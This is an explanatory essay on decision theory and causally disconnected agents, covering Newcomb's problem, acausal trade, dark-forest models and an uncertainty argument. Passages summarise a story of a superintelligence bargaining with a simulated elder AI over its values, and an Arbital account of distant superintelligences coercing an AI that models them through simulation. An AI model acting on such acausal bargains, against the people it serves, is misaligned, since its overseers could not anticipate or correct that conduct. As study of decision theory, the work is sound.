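# Can agents that cannot affect each other be adversaries?

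## Agents out of each other's reach, and how theories of choice treat them

Two agents are causally disconnected when neither can affect anything in the other's region. This is true of civilisations far enough apart in an expanding universe, and would be true of the inhabitants of separate universes, if there are any. Neither agent can help the other, harm it, send it a message or find out what it did. Decision theorists, who study how an agent should choose given its beliefs and desires, still disagree about whether such a distant agent could give anyone a reason to act differently, and so about whether it could be anything like an adversary. They disagree a little about what physics permits, but mostly about what makes a choice a good one.

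### Out of reach, and merely far away

No influence travels faster than light. According to *Locally Supersymmetric Effective Field Theories of Inflation* (2022), only particles whose paths cross an observer's past light cone (the events from which light could have arrived by now) can send that observer a signal, and only those whose paths cross the future light cone can receive one. In a universe of fixed size, this limit would only delay signals. But space expands, so a signal has to cross a gap that grows while it travels. With the expansion factored out, the distance that light leaving today will ever cover is c ∫ dt / a(t), taken from now to the end of time, where a(t) is the factor by which the universe has stretched. If the integral is finite, it gives the distance to an event horizon, and light that leaves a galaxy beyond that horizon today will never arrive here, as *An Introduction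 into the Theory of Cosmological Structure Formation* (2012) explains. Our universe has such a horizon because dark energy now dominates it and accelerates the expansion, according to *Through the Looking Glass* (2010). This assumes that the acceleration continues. If dark energy faded and the acceleration stopped for good, the integral would grow without limit, and a civilisation that had seemed unreachable would only be very far away.

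Cosmologists also use "causally disconnected" in a weaker sense, for regions between which light has not yet had time to travel since the Big Bang, as in *A second-order stochastic effective theory for the long-distance behaviour of scalar fields* (2024). The limit in that case is the particle horizon. According to *Stochastic Processes in Mesoscale Physics and the Early Universe* (2023), two observers beyond each other's particle horizon could never have communicated before now, whereas two beyond each other's event horizon will never be able to communicate in the future. Ordinary reasoning about consequences still covers an agent whose first signal will take ten billion years to get here. Two agents may also have shared a past and then lost contact permanently, so disconnection can hold from some date onwards. Civilisations slightly beyond each other's event horizon could still both send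 ships to a place halfway between them and interfere with each other's plans there. To rule this out, they need to be more than twice the horizon distance apart.

This complication doesn't arise with separate universes, because no path through space or time connects them. They need not even share an origin.

Nobody alive today can affect a person who died in 1700, though that person's acts may have greatly affected people alive today. This case does not meet the definition, which requires that neither agent can influence the other. But the later agent can no more change the earlier one's conduct than if it had happened in another universe, and the most famous problem about choices of this kind has the same one-way form.

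A simulator is a mixed case. Suppose that someone in another universe runs a program that reproduces, thought for thought, a person who lives here. The simulator has complete control of the copy: it can reward the copy, torment it or switch it off, and it can read what the copy does. Between the simulator and the original nothing passes at all. So the simulator is in close contact with one of two people who think alike and disconnected from the other. (Whether a person can tell which of the two she is belongs to the topic of self-locating uncertainty, the condition of not knowing which of several subjectively identical individuals one is.)

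### Claims that nobody here can check

In *The Fabric of Real Things* (2012), Yudkowsky argues that there can be a fact of the matter about what happens past the cosmological horizon even if no observation could ever bear on it. His example is a spaceship that flies over the horizon. He calls the claim that it does not blink out of existence at the crossing "true, but not testable". The grounds for believing it all lie on this side of the horizon. People saw the shipyard, the shipyard produced the ship, and laws that they have tested elsewhere rule out objects that spontaneously vanish. To deny that the ship continues to exist, one would have to add an exception to those laws for the one place where nobody could detect the error.

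Yudkowsky then tentatively proposes a general test, on which a statement can be true or false of one's universe if it concerns things one can find by tracing causal links forwards or backwards from oneself. A civilisation past the event horizon passes if its history and ours run back to the same early universe. A universe that shares no origin with ours fails, and on a strict reading claims about its inhabitants would be neither true nor false. That seems too strict, because earlier in the same essay Yudkowsky counts a claim as meaningful when it describes "a way reality could be", and an unconnected universe seems to fit that description. Someone who accepts the strict test can set aside separate universes, but civilisations past the horizon still raise the same problems about choice. In either case, an agent here can have only probabilistic beliefs about such places.

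### Credence, expected utility and the word "if"

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A person can have a credence of 0.3 that intelligent life exists beyond the horizon, even with no prospect of ever finding out.

An act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by each outcome's probability if one performs the act. In symbols, EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A and S), where S ranges over the possible states of the world. Under each of the theories below, an agent should maximise some version of this quantity. The theories differ on how to read "if" and on whether the agent should evaluate single acts or whole policies.

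Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a version by Brian Skyrms in which the agent sorts the world into factors her act may influence and factors it may not. Her credences about the second group stay the same whichever act she is considering. Everything a causally disconnected agent does belongs to that group. The deciding agent may have opinions about what the other agent does, and may even care about it, but she cannot treat it as better under one of her options than under another.

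In evidential decision theory (EDT), P(S if A) is the ordinary conditional probability of S given A, so an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about how things are. An event can be evidence for something it does not affect. For example, when a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will land heads too, although the first toss does not influence the second. Events can be related in this way however far apart they are. Under EDT, if an agent's choice is evidence of what someone in another universe chooses, the agent should take that into account.

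Wei Dai proposed the first updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). In an updateless theory, the agent ranks complete policies, each of which assigns an act to every observation she might make, and follows the best one. She ranks them by the credences she had before any evidence came in, rather than updating on her evidence and then looking for the best act. McAllister (2011) states the procedure in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*: compute EU(f) for every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs, call the best one f\*, and on receiving the input X return f\*(X). The motivation is that followers of CDT and EDT sometimes refuse a deal they would have been glad to commit to beforehand. The standard example is counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor asks for money after the agent loses a coin toss.

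Functional decision theory (FDT) is similar to the updateless theories, but an FDT agent treats her choice as the output of a mathematical function, and supposes that if the output changed, it would change wherever anything computes that function. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates this with two calculators on different sides of the universe. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, even if no signal passes between them and humans built one and aliens the other. A function that returns "cooperate" on some input does so necessarily, so asking what would follow if it returned "defect" is asking about an impossibility. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about impossibilities of this kind. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) adds that nobody can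 yet say, even in principle, how an agent would find out which things depend on her choice in this sense. This problem is probably worse with distant agents, whose workings nobody here can inspect.

### Two boxes

*Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick 1969) introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophy. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Earlier, a predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor has since gone, and nothing the agent does now can affect what she did.

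| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An evidential decision theorist takes one box. Given that she does, the box is 99 per cent likely to be full, so she can expect $990,000. Given that she takes both, she can expect 0.99 × $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000.

A causal decision theorist takes both boxes. Her choice does not alter the contents, so her credence p that the million-dollar box is full is the same whichever she chooses. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

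An updateless agent compares the policy of taking one box with the policy of taking both. The predictor's forecast depended on which policy she had, and the first leads to a much better outcome, so she takes one box. A functional decision theorist does the same. She reasons that, to forecast well, the predictor had to work out what her decision function outputs, so she cannot coherently hold the forecast fixed while varying that output.

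People who take one box nearly always leave richer, and their defenders treat this as a strong argument for doing so. Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. They can even grant that, before the predictor looks, it would be wise to cultivate a disposition to take one box, and still hold that taking both is rational once she has gone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor considers only which act an agent will choose, not how the agent reasons, and that any agent can collect the million by predictably taking one box. The dispute has changed little since.

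### Two rooms

In another version of the problem, a second agent replaces the predictor. Two copies of one program run in separate rooms, unable to communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, it receives $1,001,000 and the other receives nothing. Each knows that the other has the same source code, but neither knows what the code will choose until it has chosen. Neither copy can influence the other's choice, and the payoffs and reasoning would be the same if the rooms were in different universes.

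The payoffs are those of the table above, with "the other program cooperates" in place of "opaque box full". Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two problems are equivalent. On his analysis, the essential feature of Newcomb's problem is that the agent's act has no effect on whether she gets the million, so the prediction could just as well be made during the choice or after it. He argued that the best way to predict someone's choice is to put a replica of her in a replica of her predicament and watch what it does, and that a fellow prisoner is a replica that happens to be available. José Luis Bermúdez has since disputed the equivalence, and Céspedes (2013) defends it in *There are replicas and replicas*.

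Under CDT each program defects, because its choice cannot affect the other's and defecting earns it an extra $1,000 whichever choice the other makes. Both therefore end with $1,000. Lewis accepted this result, even for partners who are certain to decide alike. Under EDT each cooperates, because its own cooperation is conclusive evidence that the other cooperates too. Leslie (1991), who imagined an exact double in another half of the universe, called this kind of control "quasi-causing". It is not true causation, but he thought it just as good for getting things done. Under FDT each also cooperates, because a single function determines both choices and each program gets more if that function returns "cooperate".

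MacDermott and colleagues show that the updateless theories, which give the same answer in Newcomb's problem, give different answers here. An updateless agent will cooperate if she compares policies by the evidence they provide, but defect if she compares them by their physical effects. In Newcomb's problem, the agent who compares physical effects could take one box because her policy was in place before the forecast and helped to produce it. Here, the two programs' policies have a common cause in the source code, but changing one program's policy inside its own room would not change the other program. So when neither agent can affect the other, choosing by policy does not by itself make the other agent's conduct relevant. The agent must also count evidence, or the logical link between two runs of the same function, as a reason.

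The theories disagree even when the agents are much less alike than exact copies, and Lewis calculated how confident an agent must be that the other will match her. Let A be her credence that the other will match her if she takes the thousand, and B her credence that the other will match her if she declines it. In evidential decision theory, declining is worth B × $1,000,000 and taking is worth (1 − A) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Declining is better once the average of A and B exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. The threshold would rise to 0.75 if the sure sum were half the size of the large one.

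## What makes an agent an adversary when there is no contact

In a penalty kick, the goalkeeper has to dive before she can see where the ball is going, so she and the kicker each pick a side without influencing the other's choice. Game theorists call this a simultaneous-move game, a term they use even when the moves are hours apart, as long as each player moves without knowing what the other has done. The kick is still a contest because both choices affect whether the kicker scores, and the best side for the kicker depends on where the goalkeeper dives.

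Two agents can be adversaries even though neither agent's choice affects the other's. Causally disconnected agents also lack a common outcome, because no one in one region contributes to what happens in the other. But an agent in one region can care about what happens in both, and this connects the two agents' choices, though more loosely than a common outcome would.

### Shared outcomes and shared concerns

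The example of the two programs in separate rooms hides this difference. Each program's payment depends on what both chose, so somebody has to look into both rooms and hand out the money. If the rooms were in separate universes, nobody could. To recreate the payoffs, we have to change what the programs value. Suppose each program cares about both universes and can make, in its own universe, either $1,000 worth of goods that it values or $1,000,000 worth of goods that the other program values. The payoffs are then the same as in the two rooms, though neither program ever sees what the other makes for it. Caspar Oesterheld has proposed that civilisations in different parts of a multiverse could cooperate in roughly this way, and his proposal also applies only to those that care what happens elsewhere.

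| Relation between the choices | Example | Can disconnected agents stand in it? |
|---|---|---|
| They influence each other | Two chess players, each replying to the other's last move | No |
| They jointly produce one outcome | A kicker and a goalkeeper who move at the same moment | No |
| They are only jointly valued | Two programs in separate universes, each of which cares about both | Yes |
| None | Two farmers in separate universes, neither of whom cares about the other's | Yes |

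In the programs' case, the value of the whole is a sum. Suppose that U(a, b) = f(a) + h(b), where a is the agent's own act and b is the distant agent's. This value is separable, meaning that what each act contributes does not depend on the other act. The difference in utility between two acts a and a′ is then f(a) − f(a′), so b makes no difference to it. A causal decision theorist can therefore ignore the distant agent when she chooses, however much she cares about what it does. An evidential decision theorist can do so only if her choice is no evidence about b.

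An agent's values need not be separable, meaning that how much it values an outcome in its own region can depend on what happens in regions it cannot affect. Suppose an emperor wants to have built the tallest tower in all of reality, and believes that an emperor in another universe wants the same. Neither will ever learn who won, but how high each should build depends on how high the other builds, and each knows that the other has thought about this too. They are like bidders in a sealed auction where even the losers pay what they bid, and even a causal decision theorist would treat it as a contest. In a less competitive example, a civilisation has split into regions that can no longer reach each other, and a librarian in one of them wants at least one copy of a certain poem to survive somewhere. The more confident she is that librarians elsewhere are protecting their copies, the less reason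 she has to protect hers.

The emperor's desire is odd but coherent. Most people's concern for distant strangers is probably closer to a sum, in which a stranger's pain is about equally bad however things are going here.

### Adversaries, hazards and bad news

An adversary has aims opposed to one's own, and what it does depends on what one does, or on its prediction of that. A goalkeeper who must dive before a penalty is kicked cannot react to the kick, but she would dive the other way if she expected the ball to go there. A hazard, such as a storm, is a source of harm that does not respond to anyone, though one can still take shelter from it. Bad news is harm that one can do nothing about, such as the loss of a ship that sank yesterday.

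An agent has a strategic worry when another agent's conduct may depend on her choice, or be correlated with it, and this gives her a reason to choose differently. A hazard can also give her a reason to choose differently, but she can treat it like any other fact about her surroundings.

*First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) models an agent that wants to survive for as many time steps as possible. It has found a neighbour and must strike it, collaborate with it or do neither, without knowing who else is nearby. Its ability to compare these courses depends heavily on whether unobserved agents can respond to its choice. Suppose first that they may attack but never help, and that they do the same whatever the agent does. Their attacks on the agent then reduce its chance of reaching any given step by the same factor, whichever course it takes. It can sometimes still know that one course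 is at least as good as another, provided that the course is ahead over the whole period and over every shorter one, however the neighbour might be destroyed. If the unobserved agents can respond to what it does, it can know almost nothing of this kind. When the period includes two or more steps after the first, it can be sure only that a course is at least as good as one that its observations show would destroy it. It can still favour the course that would be best if nobody else were there, but it can do so regardless of its other beliefs only while the probability it assigns to an unobserved agent acting is below a threshold. That threshold is always less than one half when responses can arrive as soon as a near neighbour's could.

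A hazard can also reverse an agent's choice about whether to strike. In one of Dam's examples, the agent can expect to be alive for 3.56 of seven steps if it leaves its neighbour alone, and for 3.34 if it strikes. Dam then adds an unobserved attacker that strikes from the third step onwards whatever the agent does, with an even chance of destroying it each time. Striking the neighbour is now slightly better, at 2.65 steps against 2.62. Striking helps early on but provokes retaliation later, which matters less to an agent that will probably be dead by then.

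A causally disconnected agent cannot attack us, either in reply to our conduct or regardless of it. Dam assumes that no reply takes effect before light could have made the round trip, and light cannot make a round trip across an event horizon or between universes. An attack made regardless of our conduct would never reach us either. Any harm the distant agent does happens where it is, to somebody else.

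### A power that torments people whatever one does

Suppose a power in another universe is certain to torment people an agent here cares about, whatever she does. Its aims are directly opposed to hers, but its conduct does not depend on hers and she cannot protect anyone from it, so it is only bad news. Let L be the utility she loses through the torment. Since the torment has probability 1 given any act, it contributes −L to the expected utility of every act and leaves their ranking unchanged. CDT and EDT agree on this, as do updateless theories if "whatever she does" covers every policy she might have adopted.

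The ranking also stays the same when the probability is below 1, as long as it doesn't depend on her act. If it is 0.4 whatever she chooses, she subtracts 0.4L from every option. A strategic worry arises only if the probability differs between acts. If it is 0.4 given that she keeps a promise and 0.3 given that she breaks it, an evidential decision theorist would count 0.1L in favour of breaking it. A causal decision theorist would say that the difference is only a correlation and that her choice spares nobody any pain.

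Even the certain tormentor could make some difference to what she does. Believing in it may distress her, and she may have to deal with that. Her values may also not be separable. If she thinks pain matters more in a reality that already contains a lot of it, she has more reason to relieve pain here. In that case she treats the tormentor as a hazard, and she would reason the same way if a disease were causing the torment.

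If the power would stop in return for her obedience, its plan might be a threat. But that would require each side to work out enough about the other for the condition to mean anything.

### Striking a neighbour out of fear

In one case from the literature on extraterrestrial life, uncertainty alone seems to turn strangers into enemies. In *A Game of Stars*, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) argue that two species could not learn each other's languages by exchanging signals alone, because learning what an utterance means takes interaction in a shared context. If neither can tell what the other intends, each may strike first for fear that the other will, a situation known as a Hobbesian trap. In *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, Kuusela and Roy (2024) built a simulation to find out when rational civilisations would strike first out of this fear.

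In Kuusela and Roy's experiments, two civilisations occupy random points in a square, and each knows where the other is. Each has a technology level τ between 0 and 1 that rises along an S-shaped curve. It can observe and attack anything within a radius of 0.1 × tan(πτ/2), which covers the whole square once τ passes about 0.96. At each step one civilisation, chosen at random, may attack, hide (which makes its technology harder to detect) or do nothing. An attack instantly destroys a target that is in range and weaker than the attacker. The civilisations cannot communicate. A destroyed civilisation loses 1 unit of utility. Kuusela and Roy vary the reward for attacking, and treat a negative reward mainly as a moral penalty.

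The civilisations may also reason about each other at different depths. A level-1 civilisation assumes that the other acts at random, and a level-2 civilisation assumes that the other is at level 1.

About half of all actions were attacks when attacking brought a positive reward, and very few were when the reward was negative. At a reward of exactly zero, which Kuusela and Roy call selfishness, about a quarter of actions were attacks, roughly as if the stronger civilisation had tossed a coin on each of its turns to decide whether to attack. They suggest that the weaker civilisation was by then so far behind that the stronger one could not plan far enough ahead to see any benefit in attacking it. Many of these attacks were therefore probably due more to indifference than to fear, since the attacker neither lost nor gained by them.

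Fear is easier to see in a scenario where a weaker civilisation may soon overtake a stronger one. When attacking carried no penalty, the stronger one always attacked. With a penalty of 0.1, a strong level-1 civilisation attacked more often the surer it was of being overtaken, because it assumed that its rival acts at random and so might attack it afterwards. A strong level-2 civilisation never attacked, because it expected a rational rival, once ahead, to have nothing to fear from it and so no reason to accept the penalty for attacking.

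That restraint weakened when Kuusela and Roy made each civilisation unsure of the other's morals, with an even chance that the other could attack without penalty. In the four settings where the strong civilisation was most confident of being overtaken, it attacked 14, 19, 22 and 23 per cent of the time. The margins of error are nearly 25 percentage points, so no single figure is reliable on its own, but the rate had been zero in all four settings when each civilisation knew the other's morals. The weaker civilisation's behaviour changed more. It hid 31 to 50 per cent of the time, up from at most 8 per cent.

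In this model, the strong civilisation fears its rival only because the rival will one day have it in range. If both radii stayed at zero forever, an attack could achieve nothing and would still lower the attacker's payoff by 0.1, so doing nothing would be best whatever either civilisation believed about the other's morals.

Even for civilisations that can reach each other, the case for striking first depends on a quick and complete victory, and *MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013) argues that a rational attacker could not count on one. To escape retaliation, the attacker must have identified its targets, hit them and destroyed them, and no other civilisation must respond. If each of these has a 95 per cent probability, multiplying them gives the attacker about an 81 per cent chance of escaping and a 19 per cent chance of retaliation against everything it has. *Saved by the Dark Forest* (Jebari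 and Asker, 2024) adds that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that there are many more, and perhaps also some mechanism that keeps them from attacking each other.

### Surrender to an unseen elder

Kuusela and Roy's civilisations know each other's locations, so, as Dam points out, their model has no unobserved agents. In Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, a new superintelligence called 9-tsiak surrenders to another that it has never detected. 9-tsiak's goal is to maximise a quantity called A. The universe is already 12.8 billion years old when 9-tsiak wakes, so it concludes that an older superintelligence almost certainly exists, that a head start of even a few days would be decisive, and that the elder would destroy it as a competitor. 9-tsiak could not win a war, but over thousands of years it could build weapons so terrible that the elder would do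 better to make concessions than to face them. Instead of waiting, 9-tsiak simulates the elder and negotiates with the simulation.

The simulated elder says that it too was frightened when it woke, because it could not know that it was the first. It describes two stars a thousand light years apart, whose civilisations are at about the same stage of development. A superintelligence that wakes at one star may be the first, or the other star may have produced one within the last thousand years that has not yet arrived. The elder proposes that each superintelligence commit to sparing the weaker party if the other has done the same. Some pairs might go further and both adopt an average of their values. The elder reckons that each goes from an even chance of annihilation to near certainty that its values will survive.

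For those thousand years, the two superintelligences are in much the same position as the kicker and the goalkeeper. Each has to commit without seeing what the other has done, and the outcome when they meet depends on both commitments. A commenter on the story noticed that the bargain assumes diminishing returns. An agent that values every extra bit of territory as much as the last would prefer a 50.001 per cent chance of the whole universe to a guaranteed half.

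Surrender makes sense here only because the two expect to meet. If the elder were beyond 9-tsiak's event horizon, neither could harm the other, so there would be nothing to surrender. They might still average their values, if 9-tsiak cared how much A there was in the elder's region and the elder cared about 9-tsiak's region, but that would be a trade. In a later essay by Alexander, *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), two superintelligences merge their values in proportion to their strength or their chance of winning a war, so a 60 per cent favourite that wants paperclips gets a universe with 60 per cent paperclips. Agents that cannot fight have no such odds, so they would need to set the terms of their trade another way.

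The elder also demands that, in case it does not exist yet, 9-tsiak spare the biological civilisation that would one day build it. 9-tsiak objects that beings who don't exist have no leverage, and that once the elder does exist it will have no incentive to punish anyone. The elder answers that it will punish anyway, because it is an algorithm whose output helps to determine whether it ever comes into existence. 9-tsiak gives in, and so changes its conduct for the sake of an agent that may never exist. Another of the story's readers thought this absurd, arguing that any superintelligence considering the matter already exists, so it should look only at the future costs and benefits of its actions. An updateless agent would not accept that argument, since she ranks her policies without taking her own existence as given. But even this demand relies on contact, because 9-tsiak gives in at the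 prospect of meeting an elder that does exist and is willing to destroy it.

According to the LessWrong entry *acausal trade*, agents can make such bargains only if each infers some probability that a suitable partner exists. 9-tsiak infers it from the age of their shared universe. In Alexander's later account, the civilisations are in causally closed universes, and they simulate each other and align their values without any prospect of meeting. Neither side has a war to fear, so neither has any reason to take part unless it cares what happens in the other's universe and thinks its own choice has some bearing on it. *Universes Out of Sync* (Heinen, 2022) argues that such a trade is impossible whether the simulations are perfect or imperfect.

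## The argument that distant powers matter only through uncertainty

If a power in another universe is certain to torment people no matter what an agent here does, its conduct gives her no reason to prefer one act to another. This suggests a more general argument, which we can call the uncertainty argument: a causally disconnected power can matter to an agent's choice only because she is uncertain about the power or about where she herself is. If the argument is sound, a sufficiently well-informed agent could ignore distant powers when deciding what to do, however hostile they were and however much she cared about their victims.

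Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* comes close to stating the argument. It describes an AI that reasons about what causes its sensory inputs. A distant superintelligence could run many copies of this AI, leading it to think that it is probably a copy whose surroundings the superintelligence controls. The article points out that the immediate harm comes from the AI's model of the superintelligence, not from the superintelligence itself. An AI that never thought about distant superintelligences would not be open to this attack. But the article does not claim that every distant power must work this way, so the general argument below is a reconstruction.

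### The premises

1. Nothing the agent does makes any difference in the power's region, and nothing the power does makes any difference in hers.
2. A power bears on a choice if what it does, or might do, changes how the agent should rank her options.
3. The value of an outcome, for the agent, is f(a) + g(s), where a is her act and s is the state of the distant region.
4. The agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, calculated with the credences she has now.
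5. While she is choosing, she gives each of her options some credence above zero.

The conclusion is that a power bears on her choice only if she is uncertain whether she is outside its region or uncertain what state that region is in.

The statements about causal reach and about what it is to "bear on" a choice are definitions. They can't be false, though an agent may be unsure whether her case fits them. The other three statements are substantive. Separable value is an assumption about what the agent wants, and plenty of coherent people want other things. The premise about present credences is a claim about rationality that defenders of updateless theories reject. The argument needs the premise that all the agent's options are still open in evidential decision theory, but not in causal decision theory.

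### What follows under each theory

Given separable value, the expected utility of an act is

EU(a) = f(a) + Σ P(s if a) × g(s).

The distant region enters only through the sum, so it can change the ranking of two acts only if the sum differs between them.

Under CDT, a distant power makes no difference to how an agent's options compare, as long as she knows she is out of its reach. In David Lewis's version of the theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the agent divides her credence among "dependency hypotheses", each of which is a full account of how the things she cares about do and do not depend causally on her present acts. An act's expected utility is its average utility over these hypotheses, weighted by her credence in each. If she knows she is out of the power's reach, then in every hypothesis to which she gives any credence, the distant region's state is the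 same whatever she does. She may be evenly split on whether it is a paradise or a torture chamber, but the same average goes into the value of every option.

The encyclopedia also has an example of how this sort of reasoning can go wrong. A student argues that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he should not study. His mistake is to treat the result as settled when studying would make passing more likely. A causal decision theorist may similarly argue that giving in to a distant power is wasted effort whether or not the power will do harm. She does not make the student's mistake, because her giving in has no influence on whether the power does harm.

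An agent who did not know where she was would be mistaken to ignore a distant power. Some of her dependency hypotheses would place her inside the power's region, where it can observe her and respond to what she does, and her act would have different effects under those hypotheses. Dr. Evil is in this position in a well-known thought experiment about duplicates. So under causal decision theory, given separable value, a disconnected power can affect an agent's decision only through her uncertainty about where she is.

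Even a little of this uncertainty can reverse a causal decision theorist's choice. Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem forecasts the agent's choice by simulating her, that the agent can't tell whether she is the original or the simulation, and that she cares only about how much money the original gets. Let q be her credence that she is the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the original's opaque box. If she is the original, taking one box costs her $1,000. She should take one box if q × $1,000,000 is greater than (1 − q) × $1,000, which means q must be above about one in a thousand. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines the more general question of whether a causal decision theorist with suitable beliefs about which observer she is would follow the policy that was best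 to choose beforehand.

Where the agents do know their locations, Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, proves a result like the causal one for any number of agents in separate universes. He assumes that each agent's values are a sum of contributions from all the universes, and that agents of the same type have the same values, options and beliefs. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each agent does as well as it can given its beliefs about the others, and does not treat its own act as evidence about theirs. With additive values, each agent in such an equilibrium does what its own values rank best in its own universe and can ignore the other universes, even though most of what it cares about may be happening there.

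Under EDT, where P(s if a) is the conditional probability P(s | a), the difference in expected utility between acts a and a′ is

f(a) − f(a′) + Σ [P(s | a) − P(s | a′)] × g(s).

The sum is zero if her choice is no evidence about s, and her choice can't be evidence about something she is already certain of. Suppose she has credence 1 that the distant region is in state s\*. The probability that she does a while s\* is false is at most the probability that s\* is false, which is zero. So P(s\* | a) = 1 for every act a that has a probability above zero, and g makes no difference to the ranking.

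MacDermott and colleagues also discuss a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. An evidential decision theorist who would take one box if she couldn't see inside will take both when she can see the million, because she is already certain it is there and her choice no longer gives her evidence about it.

The certainty has to be about what the distant power does. An agent might know that the power exists, what it wants and how it reasons, and still be unsure what it will decide. An evidential decision theorist who knew that much could have more reason to take the power into account, because she could better judge how strongly its decision correlates with hers.

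### Being certain of one's own choice

The premise that all the agent's options are open is needed because P(s | a) is undefined when P(a) is zero. One of Treutlein's examples shows that this matters. Each agent in the example belongs to one of two equally common types and can act either generously, which is worth 2 to agents of both types, or selfishly, which is worth 3 to agents of its own type and nothing to the others. Suppose an agent is certain that ten other agents, all in different universes, will be generous. If she takes their generosity as fixed, being generous is worth 22 to her and being selfish is worth 23, so she should be selfish.

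But suppose she reached this certainty gradually. At first she thinks it very likely that everyone, herself included, will be generous, and slightly possible that everyone will be selfish. If she is generous, so are the others, and the outcome is worth 22; if she is selfish, so are they, and it is worth only 18. This stays true as the probability of universal selfishness shrinks towards zero. Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's definition of a dependency equilibrium, which counts the limit of such a series as an equilibrium. In that limit, everyone is certain that everyone will be generous. But her reason to be generous is still that the others probably would not have been if she weren't. So the distant agents' conduct bears on her choice even though she is certain what it will be.

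A defender of the uncertainty argument can reply that someone who is already certain what she will do has finished deliberating. While she was deliberating, she was uncertain about herself, and therefore also about the others. I think this reply is adequate for the argument as stated, but it shows that the uncertainty the argument relies on may be unusual, since the agent removes it by deciding rather than by finding anything out.

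### Policies chosen before the evidence

An updateless agent ranks her policies by her prior credences, so the ranking stays the same even if later evidence makes her certain of the distant state. When both boxes are transparent and she sees the million, she still takes only the box that holds it, provided that the predictor forecast what she would do on seeing the money.

A case in *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) shows why this is appealing. In it, a "brand X" compels anyone who bears it to cooperate with every other bearer, even those she has no contact with. An agent has no causal reason to acquire the brand. But if she and the other agents had a common ancestor, the ancestor would want all of them to acquire it, along with any other brand that had the same effect. An updateless agent chooses roughly as the ancestor would have chosen for her, so prior uncertainty can still affect her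 choices after it has been resolved.

| Theory | Sure where she is, unsure of the distant state | Sure of both | Unsure where she is |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | The power has no bearing | No bearing | It can bear on her choice, because she may be within its reach |
| EDT | It bears on her choice if her act shifts her credence about the distant state | No bearing | It can bear on her choice |
| Updateless theory | It bears on her choice if the distant state went with her policy in her prior credences | It can still bear on her choice, for the same reason | It can bear on her choice |

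The table assumes separable value. Its entries for updateless theory apply to an agent who considers evidential or logical links between her policy and the distant agent's, not to one who compares policies only by their physical effects.

The theories disagree about the argument's conclusion, as the middle column shows. CDT and EDT support it for different reasons, and updateless theory does not. Bostrom (2024) takes an intermediate position in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggesting that some of the prudential reasons to respect the norms of very powerful distant civilisations may depend on kinds of uncertainty that a better-informed humanity would lack.

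### A cost of 10 and a harm of 1,000

Suppose that an agent thinks there may be a power that wants her to do something. Complying would cost her 10 units of utility. If she refuses, the power may do harm that she values at −1,000. (How she could learn what it wants, when it can't send her a demand, is a separate problem.)

Suppose a causal decision theorist does not know whether she is in the power's domain, and let q be her credence that she is. In its domain, the power harms everyone who refuses and nobody who complies. Complying has a value of −10 wherever she is, and refusing has an expected value of −1,000q, so she should comply only if q is greater than 0.01. The threshold would be higher if the power were less reliable. If it harmed 60 per cent of those who refuse and 10 per cent of those who comply, she should comply only if q were greater than 0.02. If she knows that she is outside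 its domain, q is zero and she should refuse, even if she is convinced that the power is harming someone elsewhere.

Now take an evidential decision theorist who knows that she is outside the domain. Any harm falls on people in the distant region, and she cares about them. Write H for the harm, R for refusing and C for complying. Complying is better if

1,000 × [P(H | R) − P(H | C)] > 10,

that is, if refusing would raise her credence in the harm by more than 0.01 compared with complying. As with the tormentor, her overall credence that the harm will happen does not appear in this condition. If the harm is 32 per cent likely given that she refuses and 28 per cent likely given that she complies, she should comply.

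Her overall credence does limit how large the rise can be, however. The rise is at most P(H | R), which equals P(H and R) / P(R), and P(H and R) can't be greater than P(H). So

P(H | R) − P(H | C) ≤ P(H) / P(R).

For any fixed credence that she will refuse, the limit shrinks to zero as she becomes surer that there will be no harm. We can get a matching limit for harm that is nearly certain by considering its absence. The rise equals P(not H | C) − P(not H | R), which is at most P(not H | C), so

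P(H | R) − P(H | C) ≤ (1 − P(H)) / P(C).

If she is evenly split between refusing and complying, these limits mean that she should refuse whenever her credence in the harm is below 0.005 or above 0.995, no matter how closely she thinks the power's conduct correlates with hers. Between those values, whether she should refuse depends on the correlation.

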